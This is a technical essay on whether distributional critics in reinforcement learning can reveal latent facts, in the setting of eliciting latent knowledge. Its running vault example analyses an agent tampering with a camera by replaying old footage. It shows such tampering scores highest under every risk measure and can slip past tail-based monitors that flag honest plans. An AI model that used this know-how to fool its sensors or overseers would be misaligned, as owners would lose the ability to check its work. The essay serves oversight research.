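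The map also combines recordings from different days and animals. The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* lists no more than six identified neurons from any one session. Sousa considers whether only the experimenters use the variety among the neurons, and gives some evidence that the brain uses it too. When the researchers stopped presenting the odour with the longest delay, the neurons' discount factors fell, which would make short delays easier to distinguish. Removing the shortest delay had no significant effect. In the Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), Sousa suggests that the same map could lead a hungry mouse to prefer small, quick rewards and a sated one to wait for something better.

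Similar codes may exist elsewhere in the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a matching pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied the mouse striatum, where dopamine is thought to update a record of expected reward. How the neurons learn the code is less clear. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* applied the same decoding method to 40 simulated learners that follow a different learning rule.

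The two mouse studies recovered only the size, probability and timing of a reward, not anything else the mice may have known about the situation. If two odours had led to the same amount of water after the same delay, the decoding model would have given the same map for both, even if the mice could easily tell them apart. The studies recovered timing by combining many discount factors, so the equivalent in an artificial agent would be a set of critics, not a single return distribution.

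### Inferring a hidden fact

The mice expected future rewards, but a return distribution can also depend on a present fact that the agent cannot observe. Bellemare and colleagues found a small example in Pong, a table-tennis game. Exactly when a player receives the reward for a point depends on values in the machine's memory that never appear on the screen. Over five consecutive frames, C51's prediction has two peaks, which the researchers interpret as the agent's belief that the reward has yet to arrive. Because the agent's input does not include past rewards, the peak for the expected reward persists after the agent has received it.

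The general case needs a formula. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let z be the hidden fact. If b(z | h) is the agent's belief, the probability it gives to z after that history, and η(h, z) is the return distribution when z is true, then

η(h) = Σ b(z | h) η(h, z)

where the sum runs over the possible values of z. Each possibility contributes its own return distribution, weighted by its probability. A critic can learn this mixture without ever calculating b. Runs with the same history have different returns depending on z, and training combines those returns in proportion to how often each z occurs. In that case the "belief" is only what the prediction implies, and it will be wrong if the proportions have changed since training.

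There is some evidence that dopamine neurons' responses depend on beliefs about hidden facts. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, mice learned a task with blocks of trials that had either small or large rewards. Rarely, a block had intermediate rewards. On the first trial of a block, the neurons' response increased steadily with reward size. On the second trial it did not, as one would expect if the mice had used the first reward to infer which kind of block they were in and adjusted their expectations.

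An observer who knows the component distributions η(h, z) can sometimes infer the agent's belief from the critic's prediction. Suppose the agent hires a security firm that uses SEALED BOX on some nights and GUARD on others, without revealing which. Any charge for the box arrives in the morning. If the agent believes with probability b that the firm is using the box, an accurate critic predicts a return of 0.9 with probability b, 1 with probability 0.9(1 − b) and 0 with probability 0.1(1 − b).

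One evening the critic predicts a return of 0.9 with probability 0.7, 1 with probability 0.27 and 0 with probability 0.03. Only the box can lead to a return of 0.9, so b must be 0.7, and the other two probabilities are consistent with that. If the first probability rose to 0.95 after the camera showed a delivery van, the observer could tell how much the van had changed the agent's belief. A scalar critic wouldn't show this change, because it predicts only the mean return, which is 0.9 whatever the agent believes.

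Inference is harder when different facts lead to the same returns with different probabilities. Suppose the firm always posts a guard, who may be alert, careless or bribed. The probability of a return of 1 is 0.95 with an alert guard, 0.7 with a careless one and 0.45 with a bribed one. Otherwise the return is 0. If the observer can rule out carelessness, a predicted probability of 0.9 implies a 10% belief that the guard is bribed, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. But if all three are possible, a prediction of 0.7 could mean that the agent is certain the guard is careless, or that it thinks he is equally likely to be alert or bribed. A distribution over K possible returns contains only K − 1 independent numbers, so in general it cannot determine a belief about more than K alternatives.

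Errors in the critic change the inferred belief more when the components are similar. If the guard is either alert or bribed, and the probabilities for the two cases are 0.95 and 0.45, an error of 0.01 in the predicted probability shifts the inferred belief by 0.02. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.9, the same error would shift it by 0.2.

The observer must also learn the component distributions. One way is to arrange nights on which the observer knows the hidden fact but the agent does not, and record the returns. Telling the agent could spoil the measurement, because an agent that learned of the bribe might lock the diamond away, and the recorded return would then come from a different course of action.

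If the hidden fact makes no difference to the return, no method of working backwards will succeed. Suppose someone may have replaced the diamond with a glass copy during the afternoon, and the camera cannot show the difference. The agent chooses GUARD, and one night in ten a thief takes whatever is on the pedestal. The return is 1 with probability 0.9 whether the stone is a diamond or glass. If the agent's belief that it is glass is b, the predicted probability of a return of 1 is

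b × 0.9 + (1 − b) × 0.9 = 0.9

The agent's belief about the swap does not affect its return distribution. An agent certain that the swap happened would have the same distribution as one certain that it did not, even though the owner would want to know which was right.

### Chance, ignorance and uncertainty about the estimate

Even when an observer can read an event's probability from a return distribution, it may be unclear whether the event has already happened. Suppose an agent will receive 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. On Monday, the toss is an hour away. On Tuesday, the coin has already landed and is hidden under a cup. The return distribution is the same on both days, with 0 and 1 equally likely, but on Tuesday there is already a fact about how the coin landed, which the agent doesn't know.

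The difference matters for eliciting latent knowledge. If a critic for the vault gives a probability of 0.1 to a return of 0, that could be the chance that a thief will get past the guard later tonight, or the chance that a thief already has the diamond and the camera is about to show an empty pedestal. In the second case, the owner should send someone to look. Comparing predictions before and after an inspection could separate the two cases. Lifting the cup on Tuesday would change the prediction to a certain 0 or a certain 1, whereas no inspection of the coin on Monday could do that. But this comparison requires predictions for several histories, and a single return distribution doesn't contain them.

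The covered coin and the hidden memory in Pong vary from one run or point to another, and the critic learns how often each possibility occurs. Uncertainty about the environment concerns things that stay the same, such as whether a particular coin is biased. These examples are therefore consistent with Bellemare and colleagues' statement that the return distribution does not measure uncertainty about the environment.

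Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this kind of uncertainty. Their agent starts with a range of possible transition kernels and uses Bayes' rule to narrow the range as it gathers data. Each kernel implies an expected return, so the probabilities of the kernels give a distribution over expected returns, which they call the value distribution. (Confusingly, Bellemare and colleagues used the same term for the return distribution.)

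For a coin of unknown bias, the expected return is the probability of heads. The table shows what happens if the agent first treats every bias as equally likely and then sees equal numbers of heads and tails.

| Tosses observed | Predicted return from the next toss | Standard deviation of the return | Standard deviation of the value distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
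| 10 | 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0 or 1, each with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

However many tosses the agent observes, the next one remains unpredictable, so the spread of the return stays the same. The value distribution narrows because the agent is learning what the coin is like. Luis and colleagues argue that the spread of the value distribution should guide exploration, since trying an action again can reduce ignorance about its expected return but cannot remove chance.

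Anyone who confused the two distributions could badly misread a plan. After enough nights of experience with GUARD, almost all of its value distribution would lie close to 0.9, a return that GUARD never produces. It would look like the return distribution for SEALED BOX and would not show the thefts. The mistake would not be obvious from the output format, because Luis and colleagues learn the value distribution by quantile regression, the same method that QR-DQN uses for returns.

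Luis and colleagues mention other methods that train several distributional critics to represent both kinds of spread. The spread within each critic's prediction represents chance, while differences between the critics' predictions represent a lack of data. An owner with several critics might find that they all gave GUARD a one-in-ten chance of failure but that their predictions differed for a plan the agent had hardly ever tried. With enough experience of covered coins, every critic would give heads a probability of 0.5, so the covered coin would still look like chance even though it had already landed.

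## What is lost when a course of events is reduced to a return

Swapping the diamond for a glass copy did not change the return distribution, so the critic's prediction could not reveal the swap. Much bigger differences can also leave the return distribution unchanged, including the difference between guarding the diamond and letting a thief take it.

### Many courses of events, one return

A trajectory's rewards determine its return, but many different trajectories can have the same return. In the vault, every night on which the agent spends nothing and the camera shows the diamond until morning has a return of 1, whatever happens out of the camera's view.

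A plan gives each possible trajectory x some probability P(x). The probability of a return g is the sum over all the trajectories that have that return:

P(G = g) = Σ P(x), over every x with G(x) = g

Two plans can spread their probability over quite different trajectories and still give each return g the same total probability. Such plans are return-equivalent, so anything calculated from the return distribution alone is the same for both. This includes the mean, the variance, the CVaR and the output of a neural network trained to detect tampering from a critic's predictions.

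GUARD and FAULTY LOOP are return-equivalent, although they have no course of events in common.

| What happens | Return | Probability under GUARD | Probability under FAULTY LOOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard keeps the thief out and the camera shows the diamond | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The thief gets past the guard and the camera shows the theft | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows old footage | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
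| The thief takes the diamond, the playback fails and the camera shows an empty pedestal | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

To work out how likely it is that the diamond is safe, the owner needs

P(safe) = Σ P(G = g) × P(safe | G = g)

The return distribution supplies only the first factor in each term. For a return of 1, the second factor is 1 under GUARD and 0 under FAULTY LOOP. The owner could supply the second factor from background knowledge, for instance by assuming that nobody can tamper with the camera, but the prediction would look the same if that assumption were wrong. The prediction also doesn't help the owner guess which plan produced it, so if the two plans seemed equally likely beforehand, they still should.

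Training pushes the critic's predictions for the two plans towards the same distribution. A trained critic might still happen to make different errors for each plan, and a reader could use the difference to distinguish them, but it would be accidental. The argument covers only what a single return distribution reveals. The owner could also look at the plan's list of actions or at the critic's predictions for other states.

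### Perfect tampering has no bad tail

FAULTY LOOP has a low tail because the playback sometimes fails, but PERFECT LOOP has no low tail. It returns 1, which is the most any plan can return, because the camera's reward is at most 1 and expenses only reduce it. Risk measures other than CVaR therefore favour PERFECT LOOP too.

Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe a large family of risk measures, called spectral risk measures, as weighted averages of quantiles:

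ρ = ∫ q(u) φ(u) du, for u from 0 to 1

Here q(u) is the return at quantile u, and the weights φ(u) are never negative, never increase with u, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest tenth gives the CVaR with α = 0.1. Every quantile of PERFECT LOOP is 1 and no quantile of any other plan is higher, so no other plan can score higher under any choice of weights. PERFECT LOOP in fact comes strictly first, with a score of 1. SEALED BOX scores exactly 0.9, and GUARD and FAULTY LOOP score at most 0.9 because the lowest tenth of outcomes must get at least a tenth of the weight.

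The comparison of quantiles also covers risk-seeking measures, which put more weight on the best outcomes, and any other measure that never falls when every quantile stays the same or rises. Even with all the weight on the top tenth of outcomes, GUARD and FAULTY LOOP would only tie with PERFECT LOOP.

Some criteria lack this property, such as the mean minus the variance. Under this criterion, a gamble between 0 and 10 at even odds scores 5 − 25 = −20, worse than a guaranteed 0, even though the gamble never returns less than 0. But this criterion also ranks PERFECT LOOP first, since its variance is zero.

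An objective would rank PERFECT LOOP lower only if it penalized high returns. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes agents trained to get as close as possible to a chosen return instead of maximizing it. Given a target of 0.9, such an agent would choose SEALED BOX. Similarly, an owner who knew that no honest plan could protect the diamond without fail and at no cost could treat a guaranteed return of 1 as suspicious. Both approaches would fail if the loop cost 0.1 to set up, because its return distribution would then be identical to SEALED BOX's.

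Looking for danger in the low tail can even favour tampering over honest protection. Suppose the owner investigates any plan for which the critic assigns a probability above 0.05 to a return of 0. This rule would flag both FAULTY LOOP and GUARD. If the agent then improved the equipment until the playback failed only one night in 100, the loop would pass, but GUARD would still be investigated.

### From rewards to their sum

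Reducing a trajectory to its return loses information at two points. Different states can give the same rewards, and different sequences of rewards can have the same sum. The second loss depends on the discount factor, and in some cases discounting prevents it.

Suppose the vault's camera takes three pictures during the night, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each picture that shows the diamond and 0 for each that doesn't. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂.

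| Rewards at the three checks | Return with γ = 0.4 | Return with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.16 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.56 | 3 |

Without discounting, there are only four possible returns, and a return of 2 does not show which check failed. With γ = 0.4, all eight returns are different, so a return of 1.4 can only mean the diamond vanished from the picture between the second and third checks.

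This works for runs of any length if the rewards are 0 or 1 and γ is below 1/2. Take two sequences that first differ at step k, where one has a 1 and the other a 0. The 1 is worth γᵏ. The other sequence can catch up most if it has a 1 at every later step while the first has only 0s, which is worth γᵏ⁺¹ + γᵏ⁺² + … = γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ). The first return is therefore higher by at least

γᵏ − γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ) = γᵏ(1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ)

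which is positive whenever γ < 1/2. No two sequences can have the same return.

The proof also gives a way to decode a return. The first reward was 1 if the return is at least 1, and 0 otherwise, because all the later rewards together are worth less than 1. Subtracting the first reward and dividing by γ gives the return from the next step onward, which can be decoded in the same way. With γ = 0.4, a return of 1.16 gives a first reward of 1 and leaves 0.16/0.4 = 0.4. That is below 1, so the second reward was 0. Dividing by γ again gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, so the third reward was 1.

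In a 2019 talk on the work of Bellemare and colleagues, Munos used the borderline case γ = 1/2, where the rewards are the binary digits of the return. Finite runs still have distinct returns, but two infinite runs can have the same return. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … both give a return of 1.

If every possible sequence of rewards gives a different return, the return distribution contains the probability of each sequence. Suppose one plan gives the rewards 1, 1, 0 half the time and 0, 0, 1 otherwise, while another gives 1, 0, 1 half the time and 0, 1, 0 otherwise. Both have an expected reward of 0.5 at each step, so their mean returns are equal for every discount factor. Without discounting, their return distributions are also the same, with 1 and 2 equally likely. With γ = 0.4, the first plan returns 1.4 or 0.16 and the second returns 1.16 or 0.4. A distributional critic could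 therefore distinguish the plans at this discount factor, but a scalar critic could not because it predicts only the mean.

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes an agent that exploits the link between timing and return. The agent had to produce particular discounted returns in a small grid with γ = 1/2, and it succeeded. The paper's explanation is that the agent can wait a few steps before collecting a reward, until discounting has reduced it to the desired value. For instance, a reward of 1 collected after three steps is worth 0.125.

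In practice, a discount factor below 1/2 is rarely usable. With γ = 0.4, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.0001, so the agent would hardly plan ahead. If there are more possible rewards, γ has to be even lower. For whole-number rewards from 0 to m, the same proof requires γ < 1/(m + 1), and if rewards can take any value, no discount factor works.

Larger discount factors can still give every finite sequence of 0s and 1s its own return. Two sequences tie only if γ is a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1, and the only positive rational number that can be such a root is 1, so γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 produce no ties. But the returns are too close together to tell apart in practice. Over 100 steps with γ = 0.99, about 10³⁰ sequences have returns between 0 and 63.4, so at least two are within 10⁻²⁸ of each other. Even with γ = 0.4, a critic with 51 atoms spread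 evenly over the possible returns could reliably recover only about the first three rewards.

Even a perfect decoder would recover only the rewards. On a quiet night under GUARD, the rewards at the three checks are 1, 1, 1, and the return is 1.56. Under PERFECT LOOP, the thief drives away with the diamond, but the rewards and the return are the same. The two nights became indistinguishable when the camera turned the state of the room into rewards, before the rewards were discounted and summed.

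### Could the rewards carry a tag?

An obvious reply is to change the rewards. If the agent lost 0.01 whenever the diamond was missing in the morning, PERFECT LOOP would always return 0.99, FAULTY LOOP would return 0.99 or −0.01, and GUARD would return 1 or −0.01. With this small penalty, GUARD and FAULTY LOOP would have different return distributions. No theorem rules this out, since the many-to-one argument applies only to facts that leave the return distribution unchanged.

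Applying the tag, however, requires some way to measure whether the diamond is missing. If a second camera does this, the tag records what that camera shows, and a plan that fools both cameras goes untagged. If an inspector tests the stone every morning, the tag is much more reliable and the critic becomes more useful, because it can predict at nightfall what the inspector will find. But in the cases that matter most for ELK, nobody can supply correct tags, so the critic would have to extrapolate from the nights the inspector could judge. Like the human simulator, it might learn to predict what an inspector would conclude rather than whether the diamond is missing.

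Tags also affect behaviour, because the agent tries to maximise the rewards that contain them. With a penalty of 0.01, PERFECT LOOP still has the highest mean return, at 0.99 against 0.9 for SEALED BOX. A penalty of 0.2 would put SEALED BOX ahead of the other three, which is what the owner wants. But any penalty gives the agent a reason to interfere with the measurement. If the agent could leave a glass copy good enough to fool the inspector, PERFECT LOOP would return 1 again.

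An agent that maximises its mean return has no incentive to respond to the tag if the tag averages to zero. Suppose that when the diamond is missing, a coin toss decides whether the agent gains or loses 0.05. PERFECT LOOP would then return 0.95 or 1.05 with equal probability. Its mean would still be 1, so a scalar critic would not show the tag, but a distributional critic could. This is probably the best case for using a distributional critic to read tags. However, a risk-averse agent would still respond to the tag, because it lowers the CVaR, and the tag still depends on a measurement.

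The tag may also be hard to recover from the critic's output. On C51's original grid, projection would make an even chance of 0.95 or 1.05 look the same as a guaranteed return of 1. Discounting shrinks a tag that arrives late. With γ = 0.99, a tag of 1 received 500 steps from now changes the return by only 0.0066. And a tag can be mistaken for an ordinary deduction. If the penalty for a missing diamond were 0.1, PERFECT LOOP would always return 0.9, just as SEALED BOX does.

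Tagging might work for one or two important facts, but it would not work for everything the owner might want to ask about. Even ten independent yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs its own recognisable return.

### Return-equivalence among other groupings of states

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat some states as interchangeable, because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to learn about each one separately. They call this state abstraction. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) surveys the criteria for grouping states. Bisimulation is one of the strictest, while value equivalence requires only that grouped states have similar values.

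*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition of bisimulation. Two states belong in the same group if every action, including those the agent's policy never takes, gives the same immediate reward in both states and the same probability of moving to each group. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier proof that bisimulation makes finer distinctions than grouping by expected returns does.

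Return-equivalence comes between the two. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied it under the name Z^π-irrelevance, where π is the policy and Z^π the random return. They divide the range of returns into K equal bins and group two state-action pairs together only if their returns have the same probability of falling in each bin. They proved that bisimilar states meet this condition if the policy treats them alike. States that meet the condition are not always bisimilar.

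The table compares pairs of situations under all three criteria.

| Situations | Same expected return | Same return distribution | Bisimilar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD and SEALED BOX under way | Yes | No | No |
| A reward of 9 now, and a reward of 10 one step later (γ = 0.9) | Yes | Yes | No |
| GUARD and FAULTY LOOP under way, when the agent could switch off the playback but never does | Yes | Yes | No |
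| A real diamond and a glass copy, when no action can make the difference affect a reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bisimulation distinguishes rewards that arrive at different times, so it avoids the loss from adding them up. It also separates GUARD from FAULTY LOOP, because switching off the playback would reveal an empty pedestal in only one case. But it still groups the diamond with the glass copy. The lecture slides *Distributional analysis of sampling-based RL algorithms* treat the immediate rewards as the observable part of a state's behaviour for this purpose.

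Current methods for handling distracting images have the same aim. According to *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), an agent's representation should ignore irrelevant variation but distinguish states that differ in rewards or probable future behaviour. By that standard, whether the stone is real could count as a distraction, like a moving background.

Liu and colleagues also showed that an agent can learn to group by return without first estimating any return distributions. Their method, Z-learning, draws two state-action pairs at random, runs the policy once from each, and records whether the two returns fall in different bins. An encoder assigns each pair to one of a limited number of groups, and a second function tries to predict the recorded answer from the two groups. If z₁ and z₂ are the lists of bin probabilities for the two pairs, the best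 possible prediction is

P(different bins) = 1 − z₁ · z₂

where the dot means multiplying the two probabilities for each bin and adding up the results. If the encoder puts two pairs with different return distributions in the same group, some of these predictions must be wrong, so training discourages it. Liu and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and enough groups available, every group contains only pairs with the same binned distribution. With n samples, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Within a group, expected returns can differ by at most the width of a bin, so very little that matters for choosing actions is lost.

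For large problems they used an approximate version, RCRL, as an extra training task for existing agents. On Atari games, it treats moments from the same stretch between two rewards as having similar returns, and trains the network to tell such moments from randomly chosen ones. They tested it on 26 games with only 100,000 interactions each, about two hours of play. On a scale where 100% is human performance, the median score was 18.5%, against 16.7% for the same agent without the extra task and 17.5% for CURL, which learns from altered versions of the same image. Combining RCRL with CURL gave 19.6%. These small gains suggest that learning to group by return helps somewhat when data are scarce.

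In one game, Liu and colleagues also found that as the agent improved, moments from the same stretch of play came to have similar internal representations in the network, while random pairs did not. The game was Alien, and RCRL sped up this change. The researchers take this as evidence that a good representation groups situations with similar return distributions. But moments from the same stretch are also close in time and tend to look alike, which could explain some of the similarity.

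### Models that leave out what reward does not need

Some agents plan with a learned model of their environment's rewards and transition kernel, which raises the question of what the model can safely leave out. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with limited capacity should concentrate on what is needed for planning. They call two models value equivalent if both give the same results in the Bellman equation for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state. As these sets grow, fewer models are value equivalent to the environment, until only a perfect description of it is left.

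Even a planner that needs the correct expected return from every state under every policy does not need a complete model, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues showed in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021). Many different models can give these returns correctly, and a policy that is optimal in any of them is also optimal in the real environment. If a feature of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects an expected return, the model can have it change in any way. Grimm and colleagues also showed that the training of MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model in board games and Atari, can be understood as a search for such a model.

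Kastner and colleagues proved that models with the correct expected return for every policy are always reliable for planning only when the agent's risk measure depends on the mean alone. They illustrate this with a single state and two actions, with γ = 1/2. One action always gives 0. The other gives random rewards that average 0, and if the agent keeps choosing it, the return is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. A model in which both actions always give 0 has the correct expected return for every policy. But the worst tenth of the risky action's returns average −1.8, and an agent that planned with the model would have no reason to avoid that action.

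They then set a stronger requirement, that the model give the correct return distribution from every state under every policy. An agent with such a model can plan optimally for any risk measure. A risk measure is calculated from the return distribution, so each policy gets the same score in the model as in the real environment, and the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment.

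Matching whole distributions is not practical, so Kastner and colleagues trained models to match selected statistics, such as the mean and the average squared return. In three small test environments, planning with these models gave a better CVaR than planning with models that matched only expected returns. They also compared their model with a conventional one, trained to predict everything, on an options-trading task with irrelevant variables added. Their model's advantage was larger with six irrelevant variables than with two.

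A model of the vault could therefore omit whether the stone is diamond or glass. If no policy can make the difference affect a reward, the model will still predict every return distribution correctly, and an agent that plans with it will do as well as one with a complete model, whatever its attitude to risk. Reward maximisation alone thus gives the agent no reason to represent the difference. The trading results suggest that an agent with limited capacity may do better by leaving it out.

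If the agent could switch off the playback at midnight, its later rewards would depend on whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, and a model that predicted returns correctly for every policy would need some record of that. An agent that considered only PERFECT LOOP would not need that record, because the return is 1 whether or not the diamond is stolen. A network may still represent more than its rewards require, perhaps because its designers also trained it to predict camera images, but then the incentive comes from that other training.

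## Recovering the environment's dynamics from a whole critic

A distributional critic can predict a distribution of returns for every state and action. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this learned mapping a "return distribution function". The Bellman equation relates the predictions to one another, because the return from an action depends on where the action leads. Training uses the equation to derive the predictions from the environment's behaviour. Someone who has the finished predictions can try to use it in reverse, to work out the transition kernel. If that worked for the vault, the owner could find out what each of the agent's actions does to the room.

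### Two routes with the same return

An early result suggests that we can't always recover an environment's dynamics from a critic. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an agent's choices by the future states it expects, and they argued that nobody can reliably recover those states from a trained agent's values. In their deterministic, undiscounted example, one action leads from the starting state to an upper state and the other to a lower state, with no reward for either. In each of those states, the better action earns 2 and the worse one earns 1. An optimal agent has a value of 2 at the start whichever route it will take, so we can't infer the route from the value.

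A distributional critic would do no better, since both routes return 2 with certainty. Even from the optimal agent's whole critic, we could not tell whether the first action leads to the upper or lower state, because both states have a value of 2.

Yau and colleagues state their theorem for any environment with more than one optimal policy, but their proof consists of this one example. The example shows that no method works in every environment, though one could still work in some. If the better action in the lower state earned 1.9 instead of 2, the two states would have different values and the ambiguity would disappear. Multiple optimal policies aren't always an obstacle. Suppose two buttons open the same door, so an optimal agent may press either. If the room behind the door has a value that no other state has, the critic's predictions show that both buttons lead there.

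Yau and colleagues addressed the problem by recording, during training, which states the agent expects to visit. Later work has instead looked for conditions under which the learned values alone are enough to recover the environment's dynamics.

### Finding the next state from its value

Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, considers deterministic environments, where taking action a in state s always leads to the same next state, f(s, a). The Bellman equation is then Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(f(s, a)), which rearranges to

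V(f(s, a)) = (Q(s, a) − r(s, a)) / γ

Anyone who knows the rewards and the discount factor can subtract the immediate reward from the predicted return, divide by the discount factor, and look for a state with the resulting value. With γ = 0.9, no immediate reward and a predicted return of 7.29, the next state must have a value of 8.1. If only one state has that value, the action leads there. The values can come from any policy, not just an optimal one.

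If the values of every pair of states differ by more than δ, the method still finds the correct next state as long as every prediction is off by less than δ/(2/γ + 2). For values 0.9 apart and γ = 0.9, that allows errors of up to about 0.21. In small test environments with precisely calculated values, Adamczyk's method found the correct next state for every state and action.

The condition that all states have different values is harder to meet. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single reward at the goal. The optimal value of each square depends only on its distance from the goal, so all squares at the same distance have the same value. Adamczyk suggests keeping every state with the right value as a candidate, then using critics for other policies or other reward functions to eliminate candidates. In Yau and colleagues'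 example, a critic for a policy that always chose the first action would distinguish the two states, because the upper state would be worth 2 and the lower state 1.

A distributional critic can distinguish some dynamics that give the same mean return, without a second policy. Suppose a button in the vault always starts the same plan, either GUARD or SEALED BOX. Both plans have a mean return of 0.9, so a scalar critic couldn't show which one the button starts, but a distributional critic could because their return distributions differ. This requires some randomness after the button is pressed. If the environment, the rewards and the policy are all deterministic, every return distribution is a single atom at the mean.

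### Solving for transition probabilities

When an action can lead to several states, the aim is to find the probability of each. Letcher and colleagues do this with agents that have learned to pursue several goals, where each goal g has its own reward function r(s′, g) for reaching state s′. The critic of such an agent makes a separate prediction for each goal. Let

M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)

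This is what reaching s′ is worth under goal g, counting both the reward on arrival and the discounted value of continuing from there. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) M(s′, g)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The critic, the policy and the reward functions supply everything except the probabilities. Each goal gives one equation, and together the equations form a linear system:

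MP = Q

M is a table with a row for each goal and a column for each state. For a given state and action, P lists the unknown probabilities and Q lists the critic's predictions under each goal.

Suppose an action can lead to A, B or C, and under one goal these are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the critic predicts an expected return of 1, the action might always lead to B, or it might lead to A or C with equal probability. Any probabilities of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t) fit, with t between 0 and 0.5. Now add a second goal, under which B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. The expected return for this goal is 1 − 2t. If the critic predicts 0.5, then t = 0.25 and the three probabilities are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

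In general, a stochastic environment requires about as many goals as states, because there is one unknown probability for each state. (The example needed only two goals for three states because the probabilities must sum to 1.) Letcher and colleagues prove that with at least as many goals as states, the solution is unique for almost all reward functions. The exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible reward functions, just as a flat plane takes up none in a room. Fewer goals are enough when each action has few possible outcomes. If at most N states can follow any action, N − 1 goals generally suffice when those states are known, and 2N − 1 when they aren't.

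In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a single goal is almost always enough to recover the dynamics. Each action in a given state leads to one next state, so the prediction Q(s, a) must equal that state's entry in M. This identifies the next state unless two entries are equal, and each such tie requires the rewards to satisfy an exact linear equation, which almost no reward functions do.

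Designers can therefore prevent ties by adding to each state's reward a random number drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. The probability of a tie is then zero, so squares in the maze at the same distance from the goal would have different values. The designers would have to add the numbers before training, since the critic must learn returns that include them. Large numbers could also change how the agent behaves.

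Letcher and colleagues call their general method P-learning, by analogy with Q-learning, a standard way to train a critic. Q-learning adjusts the predicted values to fit the environment. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment to fit them. When the model is a table of probabilities, each update is

P ← P − αMᵀ(MP − Q)

where α is a small step size and Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The updates converge to the solution closest to the initial guess. This matters when the critic's predictions leave something undetermined, because the initial guess then fills the gap. In the example with only the first goal, a guess that A, B and C are equally likely already gives a mean of 1. P-learning would return that guess unchanged, whatever the true probabilities were, and nothing in the output would flag it as a guess.

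### How well P-learning works

Letcher and colleagues first tested the approach in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided into four rooms. They trained agents on some goals, extracted a model from each agent's critic, and used only that model to train policies for two tasks the agent had not been trained on. They then compared those policies with optimal ones.

| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return on the new tasks |
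|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The agent moves as intended | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The agent moves as intended half the time and veers 90° to either side a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | The agent moves as intended, except that four cells send it to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

In the deterministic version, the researchers followed their theory's recommendation to add random amounts to the rewards, and the extracted model had no errors. In the windy version, they limited the solver to moves that end in the current cell or one next to it, which left five unknown probabilities instead of 68. The result in the teleporting version went beyond the theory, which guarantees recovery only with 68 goals. Most moves in that version have just one possible outcome, which probably made the task easier.

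Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because its states are continuous. The agent was trained on four goals, each with a reward for bringing the arm's fingertip to a particular place. Its values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57 (0 would be perfect), yet the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. This is possibly because P-learning relies on how the values of successive states relate to each other, and these relationships can stay mostly intact even when the values are wrong. But the small error may also make the method look better than it is, because the extracted model starts out predicting that the arm stays almost where it is, which is probably close to the truth over one short time step.

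The policies trained inside the model are more convincing evidence. They were nearly optimal on three new goals, including one that required the joints to reach a particular velocity, although the original rewards depended only on position. Across 42 network sizes, agents that performed better on their training goals also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error.

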